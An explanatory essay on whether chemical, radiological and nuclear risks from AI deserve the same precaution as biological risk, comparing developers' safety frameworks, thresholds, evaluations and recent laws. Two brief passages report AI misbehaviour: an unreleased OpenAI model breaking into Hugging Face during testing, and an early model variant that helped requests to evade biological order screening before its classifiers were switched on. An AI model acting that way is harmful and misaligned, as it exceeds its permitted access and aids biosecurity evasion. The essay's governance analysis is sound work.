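# Whether chemical, radiological and nuclear risks from AI warrant the same precaution as biological risk

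## What CBRN covers and what precaution means

Armies and emergency services have grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI models adopted the grouping in late 2023, when they began to publish rules for models that might help someone carry out an attack. Several laws on AI now use it too. The four classes of weapon differ in how they injure people, how many they can kill and what an attacker needs to obtain. Much of the work on AI misuse concerns biology alone. People disagree about whether the other three warrant the same precaution as biology, partly because they mean different things by "the same precaution".

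### How each of the four does harm

The OPCW is the international body that oversees the treaty ban on chemical weapons. Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines the term to include any chemical that someone uses to intentionally cause death or harm through its toxic properties. The definition depends more on purpose than on substance, so chlorine is an industrial chemical at a waterworks but a weapon when someone releases it to kill. Chemical weapons include nerve agents, which can stop a person breathing, and tear gas, which police may lawfully use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Chemicals do not multiply, so a given quantity harms only the people it reaches.

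UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, describes biological weapons as spreading disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill humans, animals or plants. UNDRR's *Biological Agents*, a terminology page from the UN's disaster-risk office, gives the mechanism as infection or intoxication. Some of the organisms, such as the smallpox virus, are transmissible, meaning they pass from one infected person to another. Others, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax, kill but are not contagious. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from the castor bean, and they neither grow in the body nor spread between people. Both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties ban toxin weapons, and the OPCW counts them as both chemical and biological. The border between the C and the B in CBRN is therefore partly a legal convention,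 and a rule about "biological" risk may cover poisons that behave like chemicals as well as viruses that could start a pandemic.

Radiological weapons injure people with radiation from radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. *What does CBRN mean?*, an extract from a 2021 study for the European Parliament, distinguishes two forms. A dispersal device, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters the material, while an exposure device is hidden and irradiates people who come near it. The study rates dispersal devices as far less destructive than nuclear weapons, though still serious in a crowded city.

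Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting atomic nuclei, fusing them, or both. They destroy through heat, shock waves and radioactive fallout, and their electromagnetic pulse can knock out communications. All of them need fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The same European study describes nuclear weapons as potentially the most harmful of the four and also the hardest to acquire or develop. For AI, the potential harm favors more precaution and the difficulty favors less, because a weapon's destructiveness does not determine how much a chatbot could help someone get one.

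### Where the label came from

The grouping has two ancestors, one in arms control and one in military defence.

*Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) cites a communiqué of November 1945 in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a United Nations commission wrote the first definition of "weapons of mass destruction", which covered all four CBRN classes: atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included any future weapon of comparable effect. The commission dealt with conventional armaments and drew up the list to define what lay outside its mandate. It did not rank the four classes or find them equally dangerous. According to Enemark, until about the 1991 Gulf War people who used the phrase nearly always meant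 only nuclear weapons.

*The Chemical Corps' Conversion From NBC To CBRN* (Hauer, 2007), written by a US Army major, traces the term's military history through the abbreviations used by the Army's Chemical Corps. The Corps began with poison gas, then took on biological warfare in 1942 and radiological warfare in 1949. The Army adopted "CBR" as the official term in September 1951. "ABC", for atomic, biological and chemical, was also used until the hydrogen bomb made "atomic" seem dated. In the mid-1970s the Corps switched to "NBC", which put "nuclear" first and had no separate letter for radiological weapons. Army doctrine changed to "CBRN" only on 26 August 2005.

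Hauer gives practical reasons for that last change. Soldiers in Bosnia had trained for massed Soviet strikes but had to find and mark chemical sites in the former Yugoslavia. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway raised the prospect of similar work at home. The new term included toxic industrial chemicals and radiological dispersal devices, which "NBC" had not clearly covered, and came with new duties in homeland defence and support to civil authorities. Civilian governments also adopted the term. The European Commission's *Action Plan to enhance preparedness against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security* (2017) opens with the threat from terrorist networks and lone actors.

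For these purposes, the grouping makes sense. A unit that arrives at a contaminated place needs detectors, masks, and ways to warn others and wash people down, and it may not know at first which hazard it faces. One corps can prepare for all four hazards with one training course. The grouping depends little on whether the four are equally likely, equally deadly or equally easy to produce, so the people who created the label didn't need to settle those questions.

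Critics had noticed problems with grouping these weapons together well before AI companies borrowed the term "CBRN". Enemark argues that the grouping exaggerates chemical weapons, misdescribes biological ones and draws attention away from nuclear weapons, the only class he considers certain to be massively destructive. He also cites a 2006 survey by Seth Carus that found more than 40 definitions of "weapons of mass destruction". Franklin, in *The Interagency's “WMD” Terminology Problem*, observes that US agencies treat that phrase, "CBRN" and "CBRNE" (the E adds explosives) as near-synonyms, and warns that this can mislead first responders and policymakers. Enemark's complaint that a common label hides differences applies to AI too. His ranking does not carry over directly, because he compares what the weapons do once someone has them, while an AI developer has to ask how much its model would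 add to an attacker's chances of getting one.

Some writing on AI risk also treats the four classes as one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives all of CBRN a single profile: a human attacker, acting on purpose, with a capable model and a direct path to harm. Chin works through a pathway only for a biological weapon, not for the other three classes. The profile also calls the harm "internalized", which Chin defines as confined mostly to those directly involved in the chain of activity. This is hard to reconcile with a contagious disease, which can spread well beyond those people.

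### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need special handling. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025. The fullest general account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the paper is good evidence of what developers say they do but weaker evidence that they are right to do it.

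The process starts with threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack, what they would be trying to do and which steps a model could make easier. The Forum's examples differ by domain. One concerns people of low or moderate skill making known chemical weapons, and another concerns highly skilled people making novel biological ones. The developer then runs evaluations, which test what the model can do on tasks related to those steps.

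The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it or the developer cannot rule out that it has. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. They include training the model to refuse, running a classifier (a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those in a forbidden class), monitoring accounts, giving some abilities only to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, against theft. The developer then has to judge whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure. It is attractive because a company can commit to a response before the danger exists, without paying for the safeguards years before they are needed.

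The Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for such treatment: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen fast or be impossible to undo. The Forum presents CBRN risks as having these features as a class. It does not assess each domain separately, which is where the disagreement over a shared standard begins.

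### Uplift and the two kinds of error

Developers try to measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with what the same person could do with other available tools. For a home baker with a good cookbook, a model that recites the same recipe provides almost no uplift, but one that can diagnose why the last three loaves collapsed may provide a good deal. A model can therefore contain extensive knowledge of a dangerous subject and still provide little uplift, if that knowledge is in any library or if the person lacks something other than knowledge.

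Developers do not agree on a starting point for the comparison. According to the Forum, some measure against whatever is available at the time, including other companies' models, while Anthropic, in the framework it had in 2025, fixed the comparison for its first assessment at 2023. A moving baseline reflects current conditions, but it permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company acts only when a model raises an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points over the tools already on the market. Ten models in a row could each add two points without triggering action, raising the attacker's chance by twenty points in total. A fixed baseline catches this cumulative increase, but it may lead a careful company to hold back a model while a less careful rival offers the same help.

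Tests of uplift can be wrong in two ways. A false negative means judging a model safe in a domain where it is dangerous, and a false positive means judging something dangerous when it is not. A false positive can involve a whole model, when a developer wrongly judges it dangerous, or a single request, when a classifier blocks a chemistry student's honest question. Stricter rules generally reduce false negatives but increase false positives, and this trade-off may differ between domains.

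### Four meanings of "the same precaution"

Someone who wants chemical, radiological and nuclear risks to get the same precaution as biological risk may have any of four things in mind.

The same precaution can mean that a developer sets one threshold of harm for all four domains, so that an attack of a given size counts equally whatever the weapon. The result then depends mostly on where the threshold is set. The Forum notes that developers have no standard figure, and cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. A very bad chemical attack could pass a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but practically none would reach several million, so a developer could apply the higher threshold consistently and never act on chemical risk.

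Requiring the same burden of proof is a separate demand, which matters when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. A developer can add safeguards unless tests rule out serious uplift, or it can wait until tests show serious uplift. Both rules lead to the same decision when a model is plainly weak or plainly dangerous. They lead to opposite decisions for models in between, where the first rule risks adding safeguards that aren't needed (false positives) and the second risks leaving out safeguards that are (false negatives).

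Others mean by "the same precaution" that each domain should get the same testing effort, with as many specialists, as much time and equally realistic trials. Less testing leaves more doubt about a model's risks, and the burden of proof determines what happens as a result. A neglected domain ends up with more safeguards than it may need if doubt counts against the model, but with too few if doubt counts in the model's favour.

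Finally, the same precaution can mean equally strong safeguards once a model has crossed a threshold. Users notice this part because the safeguards determine which questions get answered. A classifier can be strict about pathogens and relaxed about industrial solvents, but protection against theft can't vary by domain, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities in all four domains. The most worrying domain therefore determines how strongly the weights need to be protected.

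A fully shared standard means the same threshold, burden of proof and level of safeguards for all four domains. The amount of testing can still vary, because testing may produce a clear result sooner in some domains than in others.

A company can set the same harm threshold for all four domains and still take more precaution in one than in another. Suppose its threshold is an attack that kills 1,000 people. In biology, it adds safeguards unless tests rule out serious uplift, and it spends three months on those tests with outside specialists. In chemistry, it adds safeguards only if tests show serious uplift, and it spends a week on a written question set. If a new model gives unclear results in both domains, the company releases it with a strict classifier for biology but only ordinary refusals for chemistry.

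A competitor might do nearly the reverse, setting a different threshold for each domain and testing only biology in depth, but using one classifier to block detailed questions in all four. The classifier would block a water engineer who asks about chlorine exposure as well as a stranger who asks how to make a virus spread faster, even though the company has never found that its model would help a poisoner.

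## How developers and laws treat the four domains now

The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union name all four CBRN domains together and require developers to plan for the risks and publish their plans. Companies treat the domains less uniformly. OpenAI and Anthropic each started with one threshold for all of CBRN and later kept thresholds only for chemistry and biology. They haven't treated even those two equally, since OpenAI judges chemical risk by biological tests and Anthropic's first classifiers for dangerous weapons covered only biology.

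### OpenAI's move from four domains to two

OpenAI tracked CBRN threats as a single category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split that category in April. Biological and chemical capabilities remained a "Tracked Category", which means OpenAI tests for them before each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a "Research Category". OpenAI studies these threats and tries to develop tests for them, but it has set no level of ability that automatically triggers stronger safeguards.

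OpenAI's biological and chemical category has two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong protection for the model's weights, and strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

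A model can reach "Critical", the more dangerous level, in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top-priority class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Or it might carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, once someone connects it to laboratory tools. OpenAI says it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

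OpenAI's High threshold treats chemical and biological threats equally, but its Critical threshold almost leaves chemical threats out. Its example of a new threat at the Critical level is a biological agent, and the fully automated route to that level mentions only biological threats. The harm OpenAI associates with Critical is millions of deaths from an agent that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. A new nerve agent might qualify as a new threat, but it wouldn't fit that description because it couldn't spread from person to person.

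The testing is even more uneven. In the framework's fifth footnote, OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats but says it will prioritize biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. It uses the results of those tests as indicators for the whole category, so a model's rating for "biological and chemical" capability depends on how well it does at biology.

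This shortcut works if models improve at both subjects together, which is plausible for a general-purpose model trained on most of the scientific literature. But a model trained heavily on chemical data might become excellent at chemistry and remain mediocre at biology. It would score low on biological tests, and the company might release it without the safeguards that its chemical ability called for. A model with the opposite strengths would get chemical safeguards that nobody had shown it needed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards, a description that fits biology much better than chemistry.

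### OpenAI's reasons for treating nuclear weapons apart

OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk meets five criteria. Four closely match the Frontier Model Forum's list of features, and the fifth is that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI does not assess nuclear weapons against each criterion, but it explains why it moved them to the research list. It says that basic information about weapon design is public, while the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. It also points to physical barriers, including the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that legal controls on information and equipment make it impossible to study nuclear weapons development fully outside a classified setting.

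The physical barriers and the secrecy support different conclusions. If a builder can't get fissile material, help from a chatbot will achieve little, so the barriers are a reason to think the danger is low. Secrecy is a reason to think that OpenAI couldn't tell how great the danger was, because a model that could seriously help a weapons programme would be as hard for the company to test as one that couldn't. Insofar as the decision rests on secrecy, it treats uncertainty about the danger as a reason for less precaution.

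Radiological weapons get much less explanation. The barriers OpenAI lists apply to a nuclear explosive, but a device that only scatters radioactive material needs no fissile material. OpenAI calls the radiological risk "related but distinct" and says its nuclear work informs its radiological work. It prioritizes nuclear research because it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show that AI could add little to a radiological attack.

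OpenAI still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making radiological and nuclear weapons, and checks how reliably its models refuse them. If a model could enable a radiological threat, or significantly speed up a nuclear one without detection, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. It doesn't specify which tests or level of performance would show that a model had this ability, and it doesn't commit to halting development.

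### The legal floors

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents covered include a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the same thresholds for harm apply to all four. The law excludes information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from another source, which is a simple version of the uplift test.

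New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill also grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and it set a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for the harms it covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists CBRN as one of four "systemic risks" they must assess for their most capable models, along with loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers define their own risk tiers and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable, as the Code has no equivalent of California's 50-person figure.

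OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet the Californian and European requirements, names all four domains. It describes CBRN risk as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they could achieve. It also adopts the legal threshold, but words it as "greater than 50 fatalities". This leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts, which matters most for weapons that injure many more people than they kill.

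The 50-death threshold is far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack on a railway station that killed 80 people would count as a catastrophe under Californian law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The lower threshold makes less difference in biology, where the main worry is an epidemic that would far exceed either threshold.

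Apart from its definitions, the legal document changes little. Of its three CBRN tiers, the first describes a model that offers little beyond public information, and the second and third repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. No tier mentions a radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI says that its safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats and that it prioritizes biological evaluations. It also repeats its 2025 reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently, and promises more research and more discussion with national security officials.

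The law has therefore made OpenAI name radiological and nuclear risks and explain its approach to them, but OpenAI still hasn't set a threshold for either. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers situations where its practices go beyond legal requirements, but the legal document is broader in the domains and the size of harm it covers.

### Anthropic's changing scope

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally tied sets of safeguards to "AI Safety Levels". Under the second version, from October 2024, the stricter level called ASL-3 applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. At the time, Anthropic was designing the safeguards to prevent severe harm "particularly in relation to" CBRN technologies, according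 to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It planned classifiers to check prompts and answers in real time, further monitoring afterwards, and adjusted access for vetted partners.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A state is more likely than a lone attacker to have laboratories, trained staff and legal access to controlled materials, so nuclear weapons fit more naturally under a threshold about states than under one about novices.

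In practice, the safeguards were already narrower than the wording. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained in a footnote to its safeguards report that the new measures initially covered only biological weapons. It believed these accounted for the vast majority of the risk and was considering extending the measures to some other CBRN threats. According to the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic ran its own biological evaluations but no specific chemical ones. It left nuclear and radiological testing to a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and did not publish the results.

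In May 2025 Anthropic had one threshold for all four domains, but its own published tests and its new classifiers covered only one of them. Someone who read only the threshold would have thought that Anthropic held all four to the same standard.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, brought the policy's wording closer to Anthropic's practice. It replaced the CBRN thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2). CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers new weapons and more capable attackers, such as expert teams with moderate resources. CB-2 originally referred to damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Its title includes chemical weapons, but it is hard to see how one could meet that description, and the same is true of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 in version 3.3, in May 2026, to "better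 track the threat model of concern".

Radiological and nuclear weapons have no threshold of their own in this scheme. Anthropic still covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's law. Its arrangement is now much like OpenAI's, with two domains in the policy it sets for itself and all four in the one it writes for regulators. Anthropic's nuclear work with the US government, which included a classifier for nuclear questions, also continued outside the thresholds.

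When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the ASL-3 deployment standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. The announcement also shows that a threshold is hard to apply even in biology, the domain with the most testing. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biological tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

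That is a precautionary burden of proof, and it requires both a threshold that the developer might fail to rule out and tests that raise that doubt. Biology has both. Chemistry has a threshold but fewer tests, and the companies' voluntary policies now have neither for the radiological and nuclear domains.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Other developers group the four domains differently. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google DeepMind kept a single threshold for all four. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, in scenarios the company has worked out beforehand. Expected harm combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do, so the same rule can produce different results in each domain. A nuclear scenario could involve enormous harm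 and still fall below the threshold if the model barely changed the attacker's chances of success.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) also sets a single threshold for all four CBRN domains. A model reaches it if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, beyond what other public tools allow. It is hard to imagine any model meeting that condition for a nuclear weapon through advice alone, because reliable production requires fissile material, which advice can't supply. The same threshold is therefore much harder to reach in some domains than in others.

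Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome, and would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. OpenAI credits the framework with helping to shape the five criteria it used two months later to decide which capabilities to track.

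xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), which relied more on how a model behaves than on what it knows. The company's target was for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and it used filters for biological and chemical weapons. A refusal target avoids the problem of proving uplift in each domain, since a developer can test whether a model refuses a nuclear question without knowing how useful the answer would have been. But a model can refuse 19 requests out of 20 and still give serious help on the twentieth.

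The table's entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe their positions in 2025. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1 of its framework, and Meta to version 2. The table gives thresholds in shortened form.

| Document and date | Domains named | Threshold | Domains tested | Classifiers or similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry tracked; nuclear and radiological for research | Meaningful help to novices with known biological or chemical threats | Biology, as the indicator for chemistry too | Safeguards for biology and chemistry; refusals for nuclear and radiological |
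| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | All four | Same as above; no nuclear or radiological tier | Mainly biology | Mainly biology and chemistry |
| Anthropic, policy in force in May 2025 | All four | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Biology in-house; nuclear and radiological with the US government | New ASL-3 classifiers for biology only |
| Anthropic, version 3.3, May 2026 | Chemistry and biology | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | Mainly biology | Chemistry and biology |
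| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | All four | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | CBRN as one domain | Not set by domain |
| Amazon, February 2025 | All four | Enables non-experts to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | CBRN as one domain | Not set by domain |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemistry and biology | Significant uplift, or uniquely enabling a catastrophe | Chemistry and biology | Not set by domain |
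| xAI, August 2025 | Mainly biology and chemistry | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Biology and chemistry | Biology and chemistry |
| California, SB 53, in force January 2026 | All four | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Left to developers | Left to developers |
| New York, RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | All four | 100 deaths or serious injuries as first passed; later moved towards California's law | Left to developers | Left to developers |
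| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | All four | No fixed number; developers define risk tiers | CBRN as one systemic risk | Left to developers |

### Ratings for the newest models

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology and chemistry since mid-2025. In July of that year, it applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, without definitive evidence that the model was that capable. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the rating to all three models in a new family, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest. Because the rating now covers low-cost products too, any mistake in how OpenAI sets the chemical safeguards affects many users.

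OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows the kind of evidence behind such ratings. One test has 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures that biologists wrote down from their own experience, so that a model couldn't find the answers online. OpenAI also gave it to 12 experts with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the threshold that would suggest High capability. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for the questions it refused.

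For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests built on experimental data, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, it had to predict how mutations would affect the function of a well-studied human protein, and it scored 0.40 against a provisional mark of 0.60. In another, about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, which was almost exactly the score of GPT-5.6's best model. OpenAI says such marks are difficult to set, and it chose most of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The results are reasonable evidence that Astra had not reached Critical in biology, but they provide hardly any evidence about its ability to help with a chemical weapon.

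The same gap appears in a model that OpenAI made for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities, but all eight tests it lists under "Biological and Chemical" risk are biological. OpenAI evidently can measure skill in chemistry, but here it does so to show what the model can do for drug discovery.

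OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again lists the evaluations for this category's High and Critical levels under headings that refer only to biology.

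SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. The most important finding was that an early variant, tested with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

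The classifiers would have hidden the model's weakness from ordinary users, and the outside testers found it only because OpenAI gave them a version without the classifiers. A similar weakness in handling chemical or radiological requests might go unnoticed if no specialists ran the equivalent test.

OpenAI may soon change the categories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and the company had found that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Both problems concerned hacking and control of the model, so they gave OpenAI no particular reason to reconsider how it treats chemical or nuclear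 risk. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, and it rated its November models on the same High and Critical scale introduced in April 2025.

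## Four views on whether the standard should be shared

Lawmakers have kept the four domains together, while OpenAI and Anthropic have largely separated them. Researchers, companies and security specialists disagree about which arrangement is better, and most of their writing supports one of four positions. Most of them were addressing narrower questions, such as how to compare companies or why a chatbot developer should worry about viruses, so readers have to fill in some of the reasoning to judge the positions.

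### One standard for all four

California's law and Amazon's framework both come close to a single standard, but the case for one has to be pieced together from work on related problems. It starts from the idea that a death matters equally whatever weapon caused it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much and then work out which model abilities would create that much risk. Its example is a rule that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage through cybercrime must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A company could write the same kind of rule for any weapon.

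Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this idea as a calculation. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. As an invented example, suppose poisoners make 20 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of killing 30 people, and someone tries to start an epidemic once a decade, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 300,000. Both come to 30 expected deaths a year, so a model that doubled the chance of success would add 30 expected deaths a year in either domain. If only expected deaths matter, a developer has no reason to treat the two differently.

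A defender of the shared standard could add that today's ranking of the four domains may be wrong. Developers put biology first and then test mostly biology, so they could be mistaken about the other domains for a long time without noticing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that covered all four domains and aimed every scenario at 100 casualties or more. The team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold in its voluntary policy. The team used the same bar in every domain but not the same test, since it set different limits on participants' education in each domain and gave the nuclear group a different sequence of tasks.

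A single rule should also be easier to audit. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies word their thresholds differently and often test them by private methods. A company with weak thresholds can then claim to do as much as its rivals, which puts pressure on the rivals to relax theirs. They propose a common minimum standard with a shared way of measuring it, and any company may be stricter. Their argument compares companies, though, and covers cyber attacks, biology and automated AI research, so extending it to the four CBRN domains is a reconstruction. On that reading, one rule for all four would prevent a company from moving an awkward risk into a category that has no threshold.

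Their results show how hard that would be. They could apply the method to cyber attacks, but had to supply many of the inputs from their own judgement. In biology they found too little evidence for a defensible number, and for automated AI research they measured the pace of progress instead of expected harm. If the method doesn't yet produce a number for biology, which has had the most study of the four, it is unlikely to produce one for radiological weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise warns that risk thresholds, though more principled than capability thresholds, are harder to evaluate reliably, and it advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when they make decisions.

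### Agents between chemistry and biology

Some agents belong to both chemistry and biology, which makes separate standards awkward. Toxins are the best-known example, and some are at least as toxic as traditional nerve agents, according to an OPCW presentation for diplomats. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, appear in the chemical treaty's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals.

Bioregulators are substances that the body makes to control its functions, including those of the brain, and chemists can copy or modify them. According to the OPCW, views differ on whether the biological weapons treaty covers them.

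Crowley and Dando (2023), in *Lost in the Gap*, argue that the two treaties were meant to cover toxins and bioregulators between them but have left a gap. They quote the weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who warned that the people implementing each treaty had used the overlap to leave the subject to the other treaty. In one of their examples, Syria gave too little information about its toxin work when it declared its chemical weapons in 2013. The following year it declared a facility that had produced ricin, but said it had disposed of all the ricin before joining the chemical weapons treaty. The OPCW verified that the facility was destroyed but had no stockpile to inspect.

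A developer with strict rules for biology and looser ones for chemistry could create a similar gap. Ricin is a poison that doesn't spread, so the developer's biologists might leave it to the chemists, who might leave it to the biologists because it comes from a plant. Gupta and colleagues counted it as biological, whereas the OPCW lists it as a scheduled chemical. Under a shared standard, the classification wouldn't matter. But a company could also close the gap by applying its stricter rule to everything that falls under both treaties. That would cover ricin without making the rules for industrial solvents as strict as those for viruses.

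Some safeguards may work in both domains too. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers considered measures that researchers had proposed mainly for biological AI models. The group thought similar measures might suit companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. These companies could check users' identities, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. If developers can reuse what they have built for biology, extending the same protection to chemistry will cost them less.

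### Biology apart

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes the clearest case for putting biology first. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The post is for sceptics who wonder why the maker of a general-purpose model would single out biology, and it gives two reasons.

Anthropic gives two reasons for particular concern about biological weapons. First, an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, which Anthropic considers different in kind from the effects of more local weapons. Second, material barriers may have fallen. Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting biological supplies and equipment used to act as a "passive" defence, which cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory products have weakened. When materials were the main obstacle, advice from a chatbot would have made little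 difference. As materials become easier to get, lack of knowledge stops a larger share of would-be attackers, and a model can supply that knowledge.

Neither reason singles out biology on its own. Nuclear weapons would rank at least as high on scale of harm alone, and some chemical or radiological weapons might on access to materials alone. The case for treating biology differently is that it may combine potentially enormous harm with accessible materials. This comparison is a reconstruction, since Anthropic doesn't discuss the other three domains individually or say whether barriers have also fallen in chemistry. If the barriers in chemistry have fallen too, the case depends mostly on the scale of the harm.

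The greater danger of biology does not by itself justify a different burden of proof. Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards without proof of serious uplift, and a company that acts on doubt in this way will often add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. It may gladly accept that if missing a real danger could contribute to a pandemic, but it has less reason to if the worst plausible result is an attack that kills 100 people. On this reasoning, a developer can apply strict safeguards in biology while it waits for stronger evidence in chemistry.

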